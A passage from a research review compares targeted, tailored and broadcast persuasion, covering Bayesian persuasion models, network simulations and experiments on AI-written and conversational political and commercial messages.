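The accounting formula takes the direct effect as given. Economists have also studied how a sender should design messages for people who know that it is trying to influence them. In a model of Bayesian persuasion, associated with a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender commits to a binding rule for what to report in each situation. Receivers know the rule and use probability theory to work out what each report implies. The sender can choose a rule that gives the same report in some good and bad cases.

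For example, suppose three councillors vote on a stadium. Each thinks it has a one in three chance of paying for itself, and will vote yes if that chance rises to at least 50%. The developer needs two votes and wants the stadium built whether or not it will pay for itself. Imagine 60 such proposals, 20 good and 40 bad.

If the developer publishes one report for everybody, its best rule is to issue a favourable report on all 20 good stadiums and 20 of the bad ones. A favourable report then means a 50% chance that the stadium is good, so all three councillors vote yes and the developer wins 40 votes out of 60. If it endorsed any more bad stadiums, the chance would fall below 50% and nobody would trust its reports.

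Suppose instead that the developer sends each councillor a private report and the councillors don't talk to each other. All three get a favourable report for each good stadium. For 30 of the 40 bad ones, exactly two councillors, picked at random, get one. On average, each councillor then receives 20 favourable reports about good stadiums and 20 about bad ones, so a favourable report still means a 50% chance that the stadium is good. But the developer now wins 50 votes out of 60, because it no longer sends misleading reports to a third councillor whose vote it doesn't need.

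This gain depends on coordinating the messages. If the developer decided separately for each councillor whether to send a favourable report on a bad stadium, with a 50% chance each time, then in half of the bad cases at least two councillors would receive a favourable report. The developer would win 40 votes, no more than with a public report. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) cites Wang (2013), who found that a public signal always beats independent private signals in a voting game. A campaign whose chatbot handles each conversation separately may be closer to Wang's case than to the coordinated one.

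The three councillors are identical, so the developer gains from private delivery and not from tailoring. Tailoring can add to this gain when people differ. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) models a sender whose listeners give its statements different weights. Suppose the sender wants two listeners to end up at 10 on a scale centred on zero, but one adopts the stated position and the other moves only half as far. In private, the sender can tell the first 10 and the second 20, and both end up at 10. In public, it has to compromise on one message. If it minimises the sum of its squared errors, it says 12, and the listeners end up at 12 and 6.

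A sender can also send different people different true messages. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, describe a 2024 model by Titova in which a new politician, whose platform voters don't know, privately sends them verifiable messages about it. The politician can attract voters on both the left and the right, and win elections that they couldn't win with any public message. As in Teeny's example, this relies on voters not comparing the messages they received.

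In Eldar and Hidir's own model, campaigns choose which groups will see political content, and the content prompts voters to reflect on what they want. Eldar and Hidir use an estimate of how strongly people must prefer a candidate before they bother to vote, and find that a campaign does best to target groups that lean towards its opponent, because some of those voters then stay at home. The advantage comes from targeting alone, since a broadcast would also prompt the campaign's own supporters to reflect, and some of them would stay at home too.

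### When voters compare their messages

The developer's private plan fails if just two of the three councillors compare their reports. In 20 of the 30 bad cases where the developer sends two favourable reports, only one of the pair has a favourable report, so both know that the stadium is bad. The developer can then do no better than the public rule, which wins 40 votes.

Conversation doesn't always hurt the sender, however. In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi give the example of a company that needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its software. The clients start with a one in three belief that it is good and adopt it if that rises to 50%. Each sees the messages of the people they are linked to. With the best plan for each network, the company's chance of success is:

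- 14/15 (93%) if nobody talks
- 8/9 (89%) if eight of the clients talk in pairs and the ninth talks to nobody
- 14/15 (93%) if the nine form a circle and each talks to two neighbours
- 2/3 (67%) if everybody talks to everybody, the same as with a public message.

When clients are in pairs, both members have the same information and make the same decision, so the company can't always persuade exactly five people when the software is bad. In a circle, each client sees more messages, but no client sees all the messages that another sees. Client 2 sees the messages to clients 1, 2 and 3, while client 3 sees those to 2, 3 and 4. These differences let the company mislead five people without giving any of them enough information to notice.

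Kerman and colleagues also work out the limits of private messaging. Let p be the initial chance that the product is good, n the number of receivers and k the number the sender needs to persuade. A public message succeeds with probability 2p. Private messages to people who don't talk to each other succeed with probability p(n + k)/k, provided that p is low enough for this to stay below 1. For a bare majority in a large electorate, this is about one and a half times the public probability. The advantage shrinks as the sender needs more people, and disappears when it needs everybody. However much the receivers talk, the sender's chance of success stays between the public and private values.

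The researchers then look for networks in which extra links would help the sender. One network has separate groups of equal size, and everyone talks to everyone else in their own group. If the sender needs more than half of all receivers but not all of them, it does worse with these groups than it would if no receivers talked to each other. Linking each member to counterparts in the other groups, such as managers in different departments, can restore the sender's maximum. Certain new links between outsiders and a large group gathered around one well-connected person can also restore it. But if that person already talks to everyone in the network and the others don't talk among themselves, no extra link helps the sender. Whenever extra links help the sender, the receivers end up with the wrong outcome more often.

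These results require a sender that knows who talks to whom, plans all the messages together and commits to a rule that every receiver understands. They also require receivers to pass on their messages accurately and work out correctly what those messages imply. An AI might plan millions of messages together, but few campaigns know which of their recipients will talk. The model also has no onward spread in the sense used here, because every receiver gets a message from the sender and talking only gives people more information about messages already sent.

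### Messages that only some people pass on

Zhang's model does allow messages to reach new people. In it, a drug company wants to persuade sceptics that its product works, while believers would already buy it. Publishing trial results could win over the sceptics, but bad results might put off the believers. The company can either publish the results to everyone or give them to a few chosen people, who pass them on only if the results persuade them to buy the drug.

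The second plan lets the company start with sceptics, but the news has to go viral to influence many people, and the company then can't control who sees it. If sceptics and believers have similar numbers of contacts, Zhang proves that a company that wants only to maximise its average number of buyers can't do better than publishing. The result also holds if people mostly talk to others who share their view, or if believers have more contacts than sceptics. Spreading the news through the network can be better if sceptics are much better connected than believers, because sceptics then hear it more often.

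A message that spreads through a network can also be better than a public one if the company prefers a dependable, moderate result to a gamble. A public message persuades all or none of the believers, and all or none of the sceptics, while one that spreads through a network misses some people. Candidates in an election can have a similar preference. If believers are already close to a majority, a candidate needs only a few sceptics and gains little from a landslide. If believers are far from a majority, the candidate usually needs the broad reach of a public message.

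These results depend heavily on the assumption that the company initially contacts only a tiny fraction of the population. Zhang points out that the company could achieve the best possible average result if it could contact every sceptic directly. It would tell the believers nothing and privately warn the sceptics about some of the bad drugs, so that hearing nothing would reassure them. An AI system that can write to everyone is closer to this case than to the one in which public messages work better.

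### Simulated campaigns

Agent-based models simulate each person instead of using equations for a whole population. Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, simulated elections between two candidates over 50 days, with 10,000 voters. One candidate contacted 20 voters a day, choosing only people who were fairly undecided, found the candidate credible and were likely to vote. The other contacted voters at random.

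Voters adjusted their beliefs according to how trustworthy and expert they considered the candidate. *Targeting Your Preferences*, a 2021 extension of the model, gives an example. A voter who thinks a policy has a 57% chance of being right moves to 66% after hearing support for it from a candidate they find fairly credible, or to 79% if they find the candidate extremely credible. Support from a candidate the voter distrusts makes the voter less favourable to the policy.

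When both candidates contacted equal numbers of voters, the one who chose which voters to contact always beat the one who contacted them at random. If voters on average liked both candidates, the random campaigner had to contact about 4.7 times as many people to tie, or 94 a day. A more credible random campaigner still had to contact about 2.2 times as many. An unpopular candidate who contacted people at random lost support by contacting more of them, because so many of the contacts backfired.

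Most of this advantage comes from assuming that the targeting candidate knows exactly what every voter thinks and that contact with a distrustful voter does harm. Madsen and Pilditch acknowledge that poor data would lead to mistakes. Both candidates also make the same kind of appeal to everyone they contact, so the simulation tests targeting rather than tailoring. *Targeting Your Preferences* (2021) adds a simple form of tailoring by letting the targeting candidate choose which issue to raise with each voter. That candidate keeps its advantage among voters with more varied concerns.

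The random campaigner doesn't represent a broadcaster well, though. Even at 94 contacts a day, it makes only 4,700 contacts during the campaign, fewer than one per voter, and no voter knows that others have heard the same thing. Voters in the 2018 simulation also never talk to each other, so the onward rate is zero by design. By the accounting formula, onward spread alone would make up a 4.7-fold disadvantage at a rate of about 0.79, and a 2.2-fold disadvantage at about 0.55. These figures are rough because people who pass on a distrusted candidate's message might also harm that candidate.

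### Well-connected people and advertising

A campaign that can't talk to everyone might tailor its messages to a few well-connected people and let them do the rest. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels*, of advertising, tested whether it matters who starts the spread. In their simulation, the chance that someone adopts an idea at each step is:

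chance of adopting = α + β × (share of the person's contacts who have already adopted)

Here α is the strength of influences from outside the network, such as advertising, and β is the strength of influence from contacts. The idea started either with a person chosen at random or with the most central person in the network, meaning the one on the largest number of shortest paths between other people.

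Without any advertising, an idea that started with the most central person reached half of a 1,000-person network more than twice as fast. Even very weak advertising removed most of this advantage. Rossman and Fisher measured advertising strength relative to the level that saturated the network within 100 steps in half of their runs. At 0.26% of that level, the central person's advantage had dropped sharply, and above 3% it had almost vanished. They found the same pattern in two email networks and in a Twitter network of more than 500,000 people. Advertising creates new starting points all over the network, so it hardly matters where the idea first started.

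Part of this result follows from the equation's assumptions that each additional contact who adopts the idea raises a person's chance of adopting it by the same amount, and that nobody abandons it. Under complex contagion, where people typically adopt an idea only after several of their contacts have, the scattered converts that advertising creates would do less to spread it. The simulation also measures how fast an idea spreads, not how many people finally accept it.

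Rossman and Fisher recommend advertising broadly instead of searching for a central person. They suggest that the early version of the two-step flow, in which many opinion leaders each have only local influence, was closer to the truth. Their argument is not a reason to prefer broadcasts to tailored messages, because α in the equation covers any influence from outside the network. An AI that wrote privately to everyone would create scattered starting points just as a television advertisement does, as long as the people it persuaded were as willing to talk as those persuaded by the advertisement.

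## Experiments on tailored one-way messages

The more persuasive tailoring makes a message, the further a broadcast must spread to match it. Researchers have tried for about ten years to measure this gain for messages that people read or watch without replying. Their estimates range from no gain to 70%, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared the tailored messages with.

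Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose advertisement A moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 2, while advertisement B moves them by 3 and 4. In an evenly split population, the better broadcast is A, with an average effect of 4 points. Showing A to Democrats and B to Republicans raises the average to 5, so the tailoring bonus is 1 point. If A worked better on both groups, the bonus would be zero, no matter how much the sender knew about each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that such differences are rare and that a persuasive political message tends to move most kinds of people by similar amounts.

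### Advertisements on live platforms

The best-known early evidence comes from three field experiments that Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017. Their advertisements reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected users who had liked pages that tend to appeal to, for example, extraverts or introverts. A beauty retailer's advertisement had a lively version and a quiet one, and each group saw either the version written for it or the version written for the other group. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The largest gains were over advertisements written for the opposite personality, which are a weak baseline.

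Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a different objection in 2018. The experimenters chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw which version, and it favours people it expects to respond. Suppose that 2% of keen shoppers and 1% of everyone else will click on a make-up advertisement, whatever it says. If keen shoppers are 80% of the people who see one version and 20% of those who see the other, the click rates will be 1.8% and 1.2%. The first version will seem to work 50% better, even though the wording had no effect.

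Later tests on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show that the wording of an advertisement does change who sees it. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), advertised a newspaper article about travel in the United Kingdom and let the platform choose the audience. An advertisement with a picture and no text reached an audience that was 63% male. When a language model added text in a style meant for women, the male share fell to 54%. Text that stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. But two of the three kinds of text for people over 55 cut that group's share from 14% to about 8%.

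El Fraihi and colleagues also tested whether tailoring increased engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and saves. They ran separate tests for women, men, young adults and older adults, each with five versions of the advertisement:

- a picture without text
- a generic text
- a text in the group's supposed tone and language
- a text with added themes that might interest the group
- a text that stressed the most relevant parts of the article.

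None of the three tailored versions reliably raised engagement across the groups. Among older adults, 14% engaged with the version with adapted language, significantly fewer than the 19% who engaged with the generic text. Among women, 27% engaged with the adapted version and 21% with the generic text, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Meta's testing tool gives each version its own section of the audience but still selects whom to reach within it, so the researchers do not treat these results as measurements of persuasion. The test was also small, with each version reaching roughly 500 to 800 people in each group. At those numbers, chance alone can produce gaps of four or five points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from tailoring.

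In all four groups, the platform charged one to three euro cents less per interaction for the cheapest tailored version than for the generic one. A campaign on a fixed budget might therefore get more interactions from tailored advertisements, even if each person who saw one was no more likely to respond.

### Choosing among existing advertisements

A survey experiment avoids the delivery problem because the researchers randomly assign what each person sees. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used one to compare a tailored campaign with a strong broadcast. They first tested many video advertisements for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 Americans. Each person saw either one advertisement or basic information about one of the policies. They then trained a machine-learning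 model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which people.

More than 5,000 other people then took part in a simulated campaign. Some saw the advertisement that had worked best overall, some saw a random one, and some saw the one the model picked for a person like them. The researchers called this targeting, but it tested tailoring, because everyone in these three groups saw an advertisement. The tailored choice was about 70% more effective than the best single advertisement.

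This is the strongest evidence that tailoring makes one-way messages more persuasive, because the untailored message had already beaten others in a large test. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but according to MIT News' *Study*, most of it came from one of the two policies. In a second experiment, the researchers used personal data to choose which of several policies to raise with each person. The advantage over untailored strategies was smaller, so tailoring the argument on a single issue evidently helped more than tailoring the choice of issue.

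The model picked advertisements using one to four characteristics of each viewer, such as party, age, ideology and moral values, and one characteristic worked as well as several. A campaign that tailors only by party needs two or three versions, and millions of people still see each one, so it could keep most of the onward spread that a broadcast gets. Nothing in this experiment suggests that messages written for one person would have persuaded more people.

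A real campaign would find it harder to learn which advertisement suits whom. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling products online can keep improving its choices because it sees who buys, but campaigns seldom get reliable information about voters' attitudes or decisions.

### Writing a new message for each person

Language models can write a message directly from someone's personal details, without the tests. Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for up to ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words in real time, each on one of four policy issues. A random 64% of participants got an argument tailored to between one and nine of their facts. Another 16% got one written without any personal details, and 10% got one tailored to incorrect facts. The remaining 10%, a control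 group, read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the personal details, so that recipients would not notice the tailoring.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with the control group. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Untailored | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
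| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correct tailoring did slightly worse than no tailoring, although that difference could be chance. On China and NATO it did significantly worse. Nearly everybody already supported the position on renewable energy, which left little room for any message to work. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and no fact was more useful than the others. If these results are typical, a broadcast message doesn't need to be passed on to match one that a model has tailored in this way.

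Participants did notice the tailoring a little. Those who read a correctly tailored message were about 4 points more likely than the others to say it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The most persuasive arguments may concern the issue itself and depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. Or it may treat every member of a group as typical, so that its messages seem stereotyped. Better models could correct the misjudgements and the stereotypes. But if the best arguments about NATO are the same for a retired teacher and a young electrician, a better model would write the same message to both.

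Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz warned in a letter against reading this experiment as proof that AI tailoring fails. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, repeating that they had tested only one model with one set of instructions and that their result might be a lower bound. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well be better at tailoring. But they also write better generic arguments, so the advantage of tailoring will grow only if tailored messages improve faster than generic ones.

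The experiments by Argyle and colleagues point the same way. The researchers gave Americans arguments against their existing views, on immigration in one experiment and on teachers' political opinions in the classroom in the other. A single generic message and a single tailored one had similar effects, generally between 2.5 and 4 points. The researchers calculated afterwards that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. A 70% gain on effects of this size would have been 1.75 to 2.8 points, so they would probably have detected it, but they could easily have missed a gain of half a point or a point.

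Argyle and colleagues also checked whether their tailored messages differed from the generic ones. They converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and plotted the texts so that similar ones appeared close together. The tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when another model summarised each message's main argument in one sentence, the two groups of summaries largely overlapped. GPT-4 had mostly presented the same arguments in different ways. That could explain why tailoring added so little. It would also make tailored messages less isolating than they seem, because people who received different versions could still recognise each other's reasons.

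The most likely reason that choosing among finished advertisements worked, while writing new messages did not, is that Tappin and colleagues had data on how thousands of people had responded to each advertisement. GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to, say, a 50-year-old Republican nurse, and nobody can test a message in advance if it is going to only one person.

Broadcasters can test their messages, and often do. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The value of testing depends on how much the messages differ in effectiveness. If a campaign writes ten generic messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, accurate tests will let it identify the best one, which will be about 1.5 points more effective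 than the average. In the GPT-4 experiments, the untailored messages did about as well as the tailored ones, even though they came straight from the model and nobody had selected the best. A well-run broadcast campaign would therefore have used stronger messages.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

In the NATO results in the table, the correctly tailored message did 4.66 points better than the wrongly tailored one but 2.75 points worse than the untailored one. Researchers who had made only the first comparison could have reported a large benefit from tailoring.

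Much of the positive evidence relies on that first comparison. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and 120 people said which they found more effective. More extraverted people tended to favour the extraverted advertisement. The same pattern appeared for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 such tests were statistically significant in the expected direction. These results show that a language model can write to suit a personality, but not that an extravert would prefer the result to a good advertisement written for everyone.

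Only the last of the seven studies included generic advertisements. The researchers went back to 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers, based on that person's most distinctive trait. People whose first Rome advertisement was tailored rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When participants rated both versions, the gaps shrank to 0.24 points and $58. For the trainers, the differences could have been due to chance. Perhaps a trip gives a writer more to adapt, since one traveller can hear about museums and another about nightclubs. If so, tailoring may work better for policies that people can support for many separate reasons.

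ChatGPT wrote the generic advertisements from a one-line request, so even this comparison did not use the best available broadcast message. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that in their other studies they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from matched messages doing well and how much from mismatched ones doing badly.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, say their results show that personalised political advertisements beat "nonpersonalized" ones, but they too measured how closely each advertisement matched its reader. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real Facebook advertisements on a five-point scale. A computer model had scored each advertisement by how much it should appeal to people open to new experiences. Participants found an advertisement less persuasive the further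 its score was from their own openness.

In two more studies of about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. No participant saw a version written for a general audience. For each unit of mismatch between advertisement and reader, ratings had dropped by 0.07 or 0.08 with the real advertisements, but they dropped by only 0.03 with ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 with GPT-3's, which could have been chance. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, from the same research group, later reported that the advantage persists when readers are warned, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025).

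In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 Americans rate one-line advertisements for an invented phone, some written for people high in openness and some for people high in neuroticism. With GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in that trait rated the product 4.14 out of 5, and everyone else rated it 3.71. Part of that gap could arise because open people like new phones more. The neuroticism advertisement did no better with anxious people than with others, and if anything a little worse, perhaps because reminding anxious people of their worries puts them off.

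In their other experiment, which used no tailoring, 800 people chose between a human-made and an AI-made advertisement built on the same general principle of persuasion, and 59.1% preferred the AI's. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63%) and to the product's popularity (62.5%), and had no real advantage with appeals to scarcity. A broadcaster can use these appeals without knowing anything about its audience. The two experiments suggest that AI's writing skill is at least as useful to a broadcaster as to a sender of private messages, but because they used different measures, they don't show that general appeals work better than tailored ones.

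A 2022 meta-analysis by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 tests of messages that matched their recipients' motivations. Simchon and colleagues report that it found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. For two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, close to the effect of the tailored Rome advertisement. But most of these tests predate language models, and Matz and colleagues say that researchers are still debating how matched messages compare with neutral ones, so 0.17 is not a reliable estimate of how much tailoring adds to persuasion.

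### Liking a message and changing one's mind

The studies also measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts compared participants' opinions of a policy with a control group's, while Simchon and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the advertisement. People can think well of an advertisement without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size still leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained.

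They estimate that removing a typical mismatch would lead another 2,490 people in every 100,000 to call the advertisement persuasive. They compare this number with the narrow margins that decide elections, but their simulation counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, and nobody measured how any of them would vote.

When researchers measure both, tailoring often affects how people rate a message more than what they would do in response. In one of the studies by Matz and colleagues, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement and one speech on climate change. People rated matched messages higher, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

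Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. When El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about advertisements the team had run on Meta, men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text as the most appealing, although it had done no better than the others on the platform. Older adults expected people like themselves to prefer the version with adapted language, which had reduced engagement in their age group.

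### When the sender gets the person wrong

Donations are a more demanding test than ratings because they cost the participant money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, in which each participant received a bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity appealed through a short social media post that was generic, tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to somebody very different. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might read a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

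In the first experiment, correct tailoring raised no more money than a generic appeal, and wrong tailoring raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received more than generic ones, an average of 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%, about the same as generic ones, but still got fewer likes. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments. The researchers think tailoring worked better in the second because the human writers were writing for people like themselves.

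The gain of 2.6 percentage points is worth about a quarter of a cent. Because all six charities competed for the same ten cents, the experiment shows which appeal attracted a larger share of the money, but not whether tailoring would increase giving when people see one appeal at a time.

Wrong tailoring hurt AI-written posts more than human-written ones. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but rated its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Neither correct nor wrong tailoring significantly changed the ratings of human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have relied more heavily on the profile it was given than the human writers did, which would make its mistakes easier to notice. On these ratings, using GPT-4.5 to tailor posts would not help a charity and could make its posts less persuasive.

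Even a useful form of tailoring can therefore fail if the data are poor. Let *g* be what correct tailoring gains over a generic message, *l* what wrong tailoring loses, and *w* the share of recipients whose profile is wrong. Then:

average bonus = (1 − w) × g − w × l

Hackenburg and Margetts found that wrongly tailored messages did about 3 points worse than untailored ones. If correctly tailored messages did 1 point better, tailoring would have no average benefit when a quarter of the profiles were wrong. In general, the benefit disappears when the share of wrong profiles reaches g / (g + l), where g is the gain from correct tailoring and l is the loss from wrong tailoring, both measured against an untailored message.

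Most of these experiments avoided such errors because participants described themselves in a questionnaire. Campaigns often have to infer traits from people's behaviour, and personality is hard to infer. If predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.35, typical of the 2013 study of Facebook likes, about 39% of people will be predicted to fall on the wrong side of the average. Many of them will be near the middle, where a mismatch probably matters less. A sender could tailor messages only for people with extreme predicted scores and send everyone else the generic version. But even among people whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average, about 23% would actually score below average.

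A person's party is much easier to find out, since many American states record it when people register to vote. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, tailoring messages to a single characteristic of this kind was enough to produce the full benefit.

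## Experiments on conversations with AI

A chatbot can wait for a person's objections and answer them, so it doesn't have to guess them in advance as the writer of a one-way message does. For example, a chatbot given no information about a voter can bring up noise barriers once she mentions that a proposed railway would run past her house.

Most experiments test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has a stored profile of the person, with facts such as their age, party and existing opinions. They do not measure the effect of adapting to the person's replies. Researchers can withhold a profile, but they can't stop a chatbot from reading replies without ending the conversation. The results so far suggest that AI conversations persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information, and that knowing the person in advance adds little.

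### What a stored profile adds

In their British experiments, which covered 707 political positions and 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of supplying personal data:

- They put the participant's starting attitude, and the participant's own written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those two items and nine further facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party.
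- They trained a separate "reward model" to predict which reply would persuade a particular person most. It used all of this information to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

Across all three methods, personal data added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without personal data moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring made conversations about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The sample was large enough to rule out both zero and a large average benefit, at least for these models and methods.

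The gain may be so small because the chatbots without personal data were already adapting to what participants wrote. A participant who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so in the first reply, which gives the chatbot much of the information in a profile. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personal details even in one-way messages, which can't adapt to a reader's replies.

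### What the 64.4% figure means

For a much-quoted study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. Each person was randomly assigned a side to argue. Some opponents, human and AI, were also told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When one debater was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with this information beat human opponents without it 64.4% of the time.

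Salvi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's side were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal facts than against a human without them. Odds 1.812 times as high correspond to GPT-4 winning 1.812 out of every 2.812 comparisons that aren't ties, or 64.4%. Two equally good persuaders would each win 50%. The 64.4% is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

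This comparison also changes two things at once, because it sets an AI that has personal facts against a human who has none. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, which would be a win rate of about 60%. But the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In a September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07.

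The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Each group that debated GPT-4 had only 150 debates, far too few to detect a benefit from tailoring as small as the one in the British experiments. If tailoring did help more in the debates, the reason may be that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only one, because a persuader that can make twenty will probably include the right one anyway.

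The debates were also an unusual test of persuasion because participants had to defend an assigned position, unlike a voter chatting with a campaign's bot. On average, participants in every group moved towards the side they had been told to argue, except those who debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them.

### Facts, speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that other changes to the AI mattered much more than personal data. The table shows how many points each change added.

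| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

The most persuasive versions made more fact-checkable claims, which are statements somebody could look up, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. Across the eight persuasion strategies that the researchers gave the models, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to use a strategy from psychology, either appealing to the person's moral values or asking sympathetic questions and listening, persuaded people less than models simply told to be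 persuasive. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had already refined.

Many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have helped persuasion, since explicitly telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

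Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Those studies used older models, and most of their human persuaders were not experts.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm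 by 5.9.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not significantly improve and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, but their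 ratings of how understood they felt dropped by only 7.

The limit changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. A comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders suggests that it was the number of claims. The average number of claims in a group predicted its persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of words did. But this is a correlation, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways too.

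The AI's lead over people was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. An AI told only to provide information evidently did not need a different approach for each group. This result would be expected if people respond to messages in similar ways, in which case tailoring would add little.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI gave them facts about what donations to the charity achieve, and this raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to persuading people to do something that costs them money, though only a small amount in this case.

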